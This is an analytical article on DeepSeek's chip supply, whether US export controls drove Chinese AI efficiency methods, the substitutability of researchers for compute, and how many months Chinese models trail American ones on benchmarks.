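A cluster of 10,000 A100s running at 30% of peak speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, nine times the compute used for V3's pre-training. It could have done the arithmetic for all the tests in the table of experiments in about two weeks. In practice, large mixture-of-experts models would have run much less efficiently on it, because eight A100s share one 25 GB/s network card, while each H800 in V3's cluster has its own 50 GB/s card. High-Flyer may also have needed part of the cluster for its trading models.

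The 2,048 H800s provide about 18 million GPU-hours a year, of which V3 and R1 used 16%. At $2 per GPU-hour, a full year of their use is worth $36 million. Together with the A100s, they could have covered even the top of the $26 million to $61 million range estimated from the other labs' shares. DeepSeek therefore didn't need undisclosed chips to develop V3 and R1, although this doesn't prove it had none.

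The consulting firm SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have far more. According to CSIS, the firm estimates that they have 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in addition to the A100s, and that the servers cost $1.63 billion. Of those 50,000 chips, 30,000 are H20s, which are much slower than H100s at 16-bit arithmetic. All 50,000 together are about as fast at it as 24,500 H100s, and the H20s contribute less than a fifth of that.

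Spread over four years, $1.63 billion is about $400 million a year. V3 and R1 would then account for about 1.5% of a year's cost, a much smaller share than final runs made up at any of the three other labs. Either most of the chips were used for serving users or trading securities, or the estimate is too high. Zhao and colleagues state that regulation limited their H800 network to just over two thousand chips. That also fits poorly with a stock of 10,000 H800s, though DeepSeek could have kept the others elsewhere.

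The H100s are the most contentious part, because Nvidia could never legally sell them to China. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them, bought after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have a reason to hide H100s if it had them, and that smugglers were moving them into China on a large scale by early 2024. Neither side has published evidence that settles the question.

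DeepSeek plans to have much more computing capacity than any estimate of what it has now. It reportedly wants 160,000 Huawei chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The site will have a capacity of one gigawatt, and DeepSeek wants part of it running by 2028, according to *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by InfoMoney.

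## Whether the chip shortage caused the innovations

DeepSeek probably had enough chips to develop V3 and R1, but its founder wanted more. In January 2025, some critics argued that the export controls had backfired, which made it a political question whether that shortage had led to the company's efficient methods.

Induced innovation is the idea that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, people look for inventions that use less of it. The British economist John Hicks argued for it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). The American economist David Popp tested it in 2002 using patents from 1970 to 1994. When energy prices rose, inventors filed more patents for energy-saving technology, and about half of the effect came within five years. Popp also found that inventors needed good earlier ideas to build on.

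One claim is that scarcer chips led researchers at Chinese AI labs to put more of their effort into saving compute. A stronger claim is that export controls sped up progress overall, rather than only changing the direction of research. Suppose the controls halve a lab's compute, and the lab responds by finding methods that get 30% more out of each chip than it otherwise would have. The shortage has changed the lab's research, but the lab can still do only 0.5 × 1.3 = 65% as much as it could have without the controls. A shortage can also slow the search for efficient methods, because testing them takes compute.

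### The case for scarcity

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) sums up its argument as "Scarcity fosters innovation" and suggests that the export controls may be accelerating China's progress. Its main evidence is V3's low reported training cost, which doesn't show what DeepSeek would have achieved with more chips.

Liang Wenfeng's statements are better evidence of DeepSeek's motives. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get stronger models out of limited resources.

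But Liang's estimates in the interview put Chinese labs behind the best foreign labs in efficiency, even after almost two years of controls. He thought they needed twice as much compute because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, or four times as much in total for the same result. ChinaTalk has since described a fourfold "compute disadvantage", which sounds like a shortage of chips, but Liang was talking about less efficient methods.

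By 2026 Liang apparently saw efficiency as a Chinese strength. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consulting firm Momentum Works, published parts of a leaked investor meeting, which Liang has not confirmed as genuine. In it he says that American labs don't develop the ability to cut costs "because they don't have to do it". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he also said DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". If so, its shortage was milder than the export rules alone would suggest.

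Outside analysts have made similar arguments. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group said that Chinese labs found forms of attention that need less compute because they had less of it, while American labs at first used more. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese labs made efficiency central to their research "largely out of necessity", because of a lack of capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Most Chinese labs would therefore have had less compute than their American rivals even without the controls.

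### V3 and the H800's slow links

The most specific technical argument concerns V3's communication software, which takes up 20 of each H800's processing units. In his newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson called this "an insane level of optimization that only makes sense if you are using H800s." He thought DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and optimized less if it had had H100s.

Only the H800's NVLink, which connects GPUs within a server, was slower than the H100's, though Thompson describes the chip's weakness as low memory bandwidth and SemiAnalysis describes it as low network bandwidth. DeepSeek needed the 20 units mostly because of the network between servers, so the same software would have been useful on H100s.

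Thompson also noted that DeepSeek must have had more arithmetic capacity than it needed if it could give up those units. In that case, mixture-of-experts was a strange response to the H800, because it mainly reduces the amount of arithmetic a model requires.

His point about the size of the cluster is stronger. DeepSeek's engineers blamed regulation for limiting their network to about 2,000 H800s, and a lab with a fixed number of chips has good reason to use them more efficiently. But this could explain almost any efficient method, so V3's design can't confirm that explanation.

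### Was V3 cheaper than expected?

Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after comparable American models were trained, and he judged it worse by the equivalent of about a factor of two in compute. V3 should therefore have cost about 4 × 2 = 8 times less than they did.

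Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he supports the controls. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3, which cost $5.6 million. On his judgement of V3's quality, that puts V3 on trend or somewhat behind it. The result depends heavily on that judgement. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the trend predicts only a fourfold saving, and V3 may have been ahead of it.

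Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim make a similar argument in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), but they use a slower trend, in which better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or 5.7 with Amodei's adjustment for quality, which also fits V3's cost.

These calculations count against the claim that scarcity produced unusually fast progress. They are weak evidence on whether it shifted research toward efficiency, because a lab with few chips might have to work harder on efficiency just to keep up with the trend. Amodei goes further, saying that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations because the company was not much more resource-constrained than American labs. His argument relies on the disputed estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips.

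Lin and Heim add that scarcity limits experiments. If it led to better innovation, they argue, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. That is a good objection to the stronger claim, although start-ups also lack staff and money. Lin and Heim think DeepSeek's efficiency may be partly due to the 10,000 A100s it had before the controls, and ChinaTalk calls its large supply of compute "likely crucial" to finding its methods by trial and error.

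American labs may also have made similar gains without publishing them. Amodei says every leading lab regularly finds improvements that cut the compute it needs, most by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2 and a few by 10. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, comparing published papers makes Chinese labs look more focused on efficiency than American labs simply because they publish more.

### Matching methods to shortages

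If the export controls closely shaped research, the new methods should use less of whatever the controls made scarce. That was fast links between chips until H800 sales ended in October 2023, and then fast arithmetic, which the H20 lacked.

| Method | Main saving | Did the controls make this scarce? | Earlier work | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of small experts | Arithmetic | Only by limiting the number of chips | Google, 2017 | DeepSeek, January 2024 |
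| GRPO | Memory and arithmetic in reinforcement learning | Only by limiting the number of chips | University of Amsterdam, 2019 | DeepSeek, February 2024 |
| MLA | Memory | Only by limiting the number of chips | Google, 2019 | DeepSeek, May 2024 |
| FP8 training | Arithmetic, memory and traffic | In part, through slower NVLink | Graphcore, Nvidia, Arm and Intel, 2022 | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
| DualPipe | Time lost to network traffic | No | Sea AI Lab, 2023 | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
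| Training without tensor parallelism | NVLink traffic | Yes | Older ways of saving memory | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
| Multi-token prediction | Training text | No | Meta, 2024 | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
| Hybrids with linear attention | Memory and arithmetic on long texts | Only by limiting the number of chips | Swiss and American researchers, 2020 | MiniMax, January 2025 |
| Sparse attention | Arithmetic on long texts | Yes, for labs that relied on H20s | OpenAI, 2019 | DeepSeek, February 2025 |
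| Muon for large models | Training text and arithmetic | Only by limiting the number of chips | Keller Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Moonshot, 2025 |
| Training on Ascend chips | Nvidia chips | Yes | Huawei, 2021 | Huawei, 2025 |

Only three of the eleven methods clearly save something that the export controls specifically made scarce. Training on Ascend chips is the most convincing case, but Huawei had trained a large model on its own chips before October 2022, though it was already under American sanctions. Avoiding tensor parallelism was more of a workaround than an invention. Sparse attention suits the H20, but it is just as useful to any lab whose models process long texts.

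Of the innovations, mixture-of-experts is the one the chip shortage explains least well, although it probably did the most to reduce the arithmetic needed to train V3. DeepSeek published its version about three months after H800 sales ended, so it must have done much of the work while it could still legally buy H800s, whose slow links suited the method poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model too.

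In nearly every row, the basic idea came from researchers outside China who faced no export controls. Barnett found a similar pattern for V3 as a whole, crediting DeepSeek with only 5 of the model's 17 catalogued innovations. Two of those five were DeepSeek's versions of methods from Meta and OpenAI.

Still, an idea can go unused for years until someone has a reason to make it work. DeepSeek trained the first large open-weight model in FP8, and Moonshot was the first to use Muon for a model with a trillion weights. The energy patents Popp studied also built on earlier knowledge. The controls may well have made developing existing ideas more attractive to Chinese labs, but the table offers little evidence that the controls produced the ideas themselves.

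### Chinese research after the controls

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for changes in Chinese AI work around American policy decisions. They first counted forks (personal copies of a project) on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the five weeks before and after four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and further restrictions in December 2024.

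On average, each language-model project gained 0.143 more forks a week from developers linked to China, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. The increase from developers linked to the United States was 0.012. The difference, 0.131, is the study's estimate of how much more strongly Chinese developers responded. The study also compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, to account for general changes in activity.

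The measure of nationality is crude. Jin and colleagues assigned a fork to China if it happened before 18:00 and to the United States otherwise. GitHub records universal time, so the "Chinese" group probably includes forks made during the European working day and the American morning.

The events also don't isolate the effect of chip restrictions. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidized American chip factories. Its five-week window overlaps with that of the October 2022 controls, so some weeks counted as before the second event also count as after the first. The December 2024 window includes the release of DeepSeek-V3, which would have drawn Chinese developers to language-model projects regardless of US policy. Copying a project also indicates interest in open software rather than invention.

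Their second measure is closer to induced innovation. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as "quantization", "KV cache" and "GPU-hours", and sorted the matching papers into six kinds of efficiency research. For each quarter *q* they calculated

change = (China_q − US_q) − (China_0 − US_0)

where China and US are the numbers of author contributions to such papers, and 0 is the third quarter of 2022, just before the first chip controls. They report that China's relative emphasis on efficiency grew after the controls, including in compressing models and running them on small devices.

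But this formula compares numbers of contributions, not shares of research. Suppose each country starts with 1,000 contributions a quarter, 10% of them on efficiency. If China's total grows to 2,000 and America's to 1,500, the measure rises from 0 to 50, although efficiency still makes up 10% of the research in both countries. Chinese AI research did grow faster in these years, as Jin and colleagues show. A rise in efficiency's share of Chinese research would be much better evidence that the direction of that research had changed.

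The timing also makes it hard to attribute the shift to the controls. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and OpenAI did not offer it in China. Chinese developers therefore had a reason to work on small, cheap models that they could run themselves, even with plenty of chips. The data also include only three quarters from before the controls, too few to tell whether the shift had already begun. Jin and colleagues claim only an association between the controls and the changes, which is all their evidence supports.

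### What earlier controls did to Chinese firms

Stronger evidence of cause and effect comes from an older restriction. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The government had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

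| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled products | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled imports from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled imports from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in related technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications in other technologies | +41.6% |

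The affected firms did more research overall, and the increase was largest in technologies related to the missing products. Chinese suppliers of those products more than quadrupled their related patent applications. So export controls can change both the direction and the amount of research.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the government chose which products to drop partly based on how easily China could buy them elsewhere. More importantly, a manufacturer that loses access to a component can still pay engineers to design a substitute, whereas an AI lab that loses access to chips also loses the equipment it needs for experiments. Patents and research spending also don't measure whether the firms ended up with better technology than they would have had without the rule.

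Firms can also innovate more while their business shrinks. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that being on the US Entity List cuts a Chinese company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%. They also cite several studies that found companies patented more or spent more on research after being added to the list.

Even the size of the chip shortage is hard to measure. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds that export controls introduced between 2020 and 2023 reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. But the trade categories it uses include many ordinary chips, and Nvidia's AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so the figure is a poor measure of how scarce AI chips became. None of these studies measures the controls' effect on AI methods.

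### Other reasons to save compute

High-Flyer, the trading firm behind DeepSeek, had been building computing systems from Nvidia chips since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Its engineers were already saving money on hardware before the export controls by choosing the cheaper version of the A100 for their 2021 cluster. A trading firm also gains from fast, well-tuned software, so DeepSeek started with people who knew how to get more performance out of a chip.

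A small budget has much the same effect as a chip shortage. Mistral and Cohere could buy any chip they could afford, yet they developed or adopted some of the same methods as DeepSeek. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek didn't lack money, but in the leaked meeting he said it couldn't pay for as much high-quality training data as American labs could. The controls may also have raised the price of the chips Chinese labs could still get, which would make the effects of budgets and controls even harder to separate.

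Price competition also gave Chinese labs a reason to make their models cheaper to run, but it can't explain DeepSeek's early work, because the efficient design of DeepSeek's V2 set off the price war. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it charged 1 yuan per million tokens of input, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their own prices. Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek had not planned a price war and had set its price slightly above its costs.

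## How far researchers can replace compute

A chip shortage slows the search for efficient methods less if researchers can make up for the experiments they can't run, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

### Research as a product of labour and compute

Economists treat algorithmic progress as the output of two inputs, researchers' work L and the compute for experiments K. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

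rate of progress = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Two teams might make the same discovery. According to Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, most models of technological progress leave out this possibility.

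F combines the two inputs into research effort:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any loss of compute. If σ is below 1, a lack of compute eventually limits research, however many people the lab hires. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and the lab then loses 90% of its compute.

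| Elasticity σ | Research effort with the same staff | With ten times the staff | Staff needed to restore the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 303% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 32% | 100% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 18% | 19.8% | No number is enough |

For σ = 2, restoring research effort to its old level requires (0.5 · √0.1 + 0.5 · √L)² = 1, so L = 2.8. For σ = 0.5, research effort is 1/(5 + 0.5/L), which stays below a fifth of its old level however large L is.

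A low elasticity limits rich labs too. With σ = 0.5, a lab that kept the same staff and got unlimited chips could at most double its research effort.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

The cleanest way to measure σ would be to give research teams random amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, propose this but note that it would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu instead looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices. If a lab keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies

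ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is researchers' pay and r is the price of compute. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers would be good substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of FLOP, because a lab may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its final training run. Final runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, even though each FLOP got cheaper. This version's estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would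 mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how much compute labs use for experiments each year, which they don't publish. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every lab and year, so the estimate reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices. It would be exactly zero if staff numbers hadn't moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio of experiment compute to training compute changed over time.

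The analysis also uses just 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and includes DeepSeek only for 2023 and 2024. Staff numbers include people outside research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings inconclusive.

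The second version is less discouraging for DeepSeek than it looks, because a lab with a tenth of the compute can still run as many full-size experiments as before if it also cuts the compute for its final training run to a tenth. V3 used about a tenth as much compute per token as Llama 3.1 405B, which helps explain how DeepSeek had enough compute to run tests on models a third of V3's size.

### DeepSeek's researchers

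The author lists of DeepSeek's papers suggest that it did not make up for scarce chips with an unusually large research staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, count 105 people in research and engineering on the V2 paper and 148 on the V3 report. The V3 report lists another 47 or so in data annotation, business and compliance. By comparison, OpenAI's safety report on a single model, o1, had 265 authors.

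DeepSeek's staff has grown since then. V4's report lists nearly 300 contributors, ten of whom had left the company, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. At least five key researchers had left for companies such as Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance since mid-2025. But the core is stable. In a June 2026 update, the Hoover Institution found that 31 people had worked on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers. Of the 271 authors whose careers it could trace, 145 had only been at Chinese institutions.

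Zegart and Johnston dispute the common story that DeepSeek relied on inexperienced researchers. The 31 people who had worked on all of DeepSeek's first five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people listed on OpenAI's o1 report. However, this compares DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's full list, and the median for DeepSeek's full list was 249. Some entries in the catalogue behind these figures also seem to mix up people who share a name, since they place DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company.

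Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at DeepSeek at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, or about $100,000 to $200,000 annually. Their counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000. Epoch AI says American pay is about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power, but its dollar figures use market exchange rates, so the real difference is probably smaller.

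At $2 per GPU-hour, a junior researcher at DeepSeek costs as much as 6 to 11 H800s running all year, while one at OpenAI costs as much as 20. DeepSeek would therefore have a reason to employ more people per chip even without export controls. V3's cluster had about 14 H800s for each of the 148 researchers and engineers, not counting the older A100s.

In June 2026 DeepSeek said it would at least double the size of every department (Liu, 2026, *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*). It advertised 33 kinds of positions in Beijing and Hangzhou, including one open to people from any profession. It had recently completed its first large funding round, which investors told Caixin had reached 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). DeepSeek can spend that money on compute as well as researchers, if it can find chips.

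### Gains that grow with scale

The production formula treats all progress alike, but some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions led to the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that an earlier study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers first removed newer components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before 2017. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

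The picture changed when they trained both kinds of network at several sizes, up to 29 million weights. To reach a fairly high loss, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers. To reach a lower one, they needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives these savings:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
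- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind published in 2022
- 2.6-fold from everything else, including mixture-of-experts

The combined saving is about 3,360-fold. The first two savings grow with compute and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold.

The extrapolation is very long, because 2023 compute was about a million times the level at which the fitted curves begin. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains. The finding that a few changes produced most of the gains is therefore more reliable than the figure of 352.

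Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have benefited more from new algorithms. A lab with few chips may also overlook a method that looks good only in large models, as DeepSeek's own small tests have shown. But V3's pre-training used about 250 times as much compute as the typical notable model of 2023, so DeepSeek got the full benefit of the transformer, as its rivals did. The link between compute and algorithmic gains puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage only if it also holds for newer methods.

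The study covers innovations only up to 2023, but DeepSeek's published results allow a rough check.

| Method | At smaller scale | At larger scale | Does the benefit grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 training | Up to twice the arithmetic speed | The same | No |
| MLA | Cache 3.6 times smaller than with eight-group GQA | The same | No |
| GRPO | No value network | The same | No |
| Constrained hyper-connections (mHC) | Lower loss with 3B weights | Slightly smaller advantage with 27B | No |
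| Multi-token prediction | Better on 8 of 10 measures (16B) | Better on 9 of 10 (229B) | Unclear |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.5 times less arithmetic than a dense model (16B) | 3.5 times less (145B) | Perhaps |
| Sparse attention in V3.2 | About 10 times less computation per token at 128K tokens | About 15 times less at 1M | Yes, with text length |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No meaningful gain on AIME (7B and 16B) | From 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME (671B) | Yes |

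The mixture-of-experts comparison is hard to interpret because the larger models were trained on much less text. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold saving, taken from other papers, but mention that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might make the saving grow.

Most of DeepSeek's own methods thus save a roughly fixed proportion of compute. This helps a lab with few chips, which can verify the saving in a moderately large test and benefit from it without a huge cluster. But a rival that reads the paper saves the same proportion, and Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold when both sides use the same method. The clearest scale-dependent method in the table is reinforcement learning for reasoning, and OpenAI, which had far more compute, had already shown that it worked.

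### When AI does the research

AI systems already do part of the research at leading labs, so research labour could grow much faster than the supply of chips. If these systems find better algorithms, the same chips can run more or better AI systems, and progress might keep accelerating without new hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to this idea.

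The table shows research effort under the formula with equal weights when labour grows and compute for experiments stays the same.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) matters little if DeepSeek doubles its staff, but it becomes one of the most important factors if AI multiplies labour a thousandfold. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, runaway progress would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve (φ > 1). Human researchers alone would then eventually produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

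Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

They set the first factor to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5 when capability is measured on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

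Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09, or 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to be rising. The result also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If it grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite suggests, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the conclusion would reverse.

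In a note published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors write that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) later modeled the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Both must improve fast enough, and they did in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't settle how far researchers can replace compute.

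DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that labour can replace compute, because DeepSeek had fewer chips than OpenAI and apparently no more researchers. It shows that a team of about 150 can develop and combine good methods with a few thousand modern chips, largely by building on published ideas, but it does not show what a thousand times as much labour could do with the same chips. DeepSeek's compute also kept growing. V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as many FLOP as V3's.

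DeepSeek's work is more relevant to another argument by Cunningham and colleagues, who suggest that past algorithms may have favoured large training runs because labs expected to have more compute each year. Human or AI researchers facing a lasting limit on compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. DeepSeek has found many ways to save a fixed proportion of compute, which fits this idea, but labs with plenty of chips developed similar methods.

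DeepSeek's methods could also reduce the compute needed for automated research, because MLA and sparse attention let the same chips run more AI researchers on long tasks. Tadepalli's model requires this kind of efficiency. But those AI researchers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

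More AI labour may also bring diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT-style model, the task for which Jordan and his collaborators refined Muon. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents were from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may get further before they stall.

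## How close these labs came to the frontier, and why

By mid-2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, although the labs that built them had far less compute. The labs' efficient methods partly explain why the gap wasn't larger. Chinese labs have also rented American chips abroad and, according to American companies and agencies, trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

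### How many months behind?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, finds that the best Chinese model trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In a separate comparison, it finds that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026.

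Estimates for single models range from about one month to eight. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity, with results that Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the most detailed estimate comes from a commentator, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

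| Models | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's tests of narrow cybersecurity skills | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
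| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary estimate | 4.4 to 5.3 |

UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so Chinese models seem to have caught up somewhat in cybersecurity. The figures for K3 date from July 2026, and Moonshot and the American labs have released newer models since.

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's results for V4-Pro show how much depends on the choice of benchmark. GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model in the comparison.

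| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

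V4-Pro almost matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind on the two tests that are not public. A lab can't train on such a test or keep adjusting a model until it does well on it, which probably explains part of the difference. But these tests also cover other skills, and the mathematics scores are so close to 100% that they hardly separate strong models.

CAISI isn't a neutral party, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. However, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it probably ran the model correctly, since it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

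K3 follows the same pattern. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cites a front-end coding test by the evaluator Arena in which K3 beat both. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks test vision or agents, and that none tests cybersecurity or very long texts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

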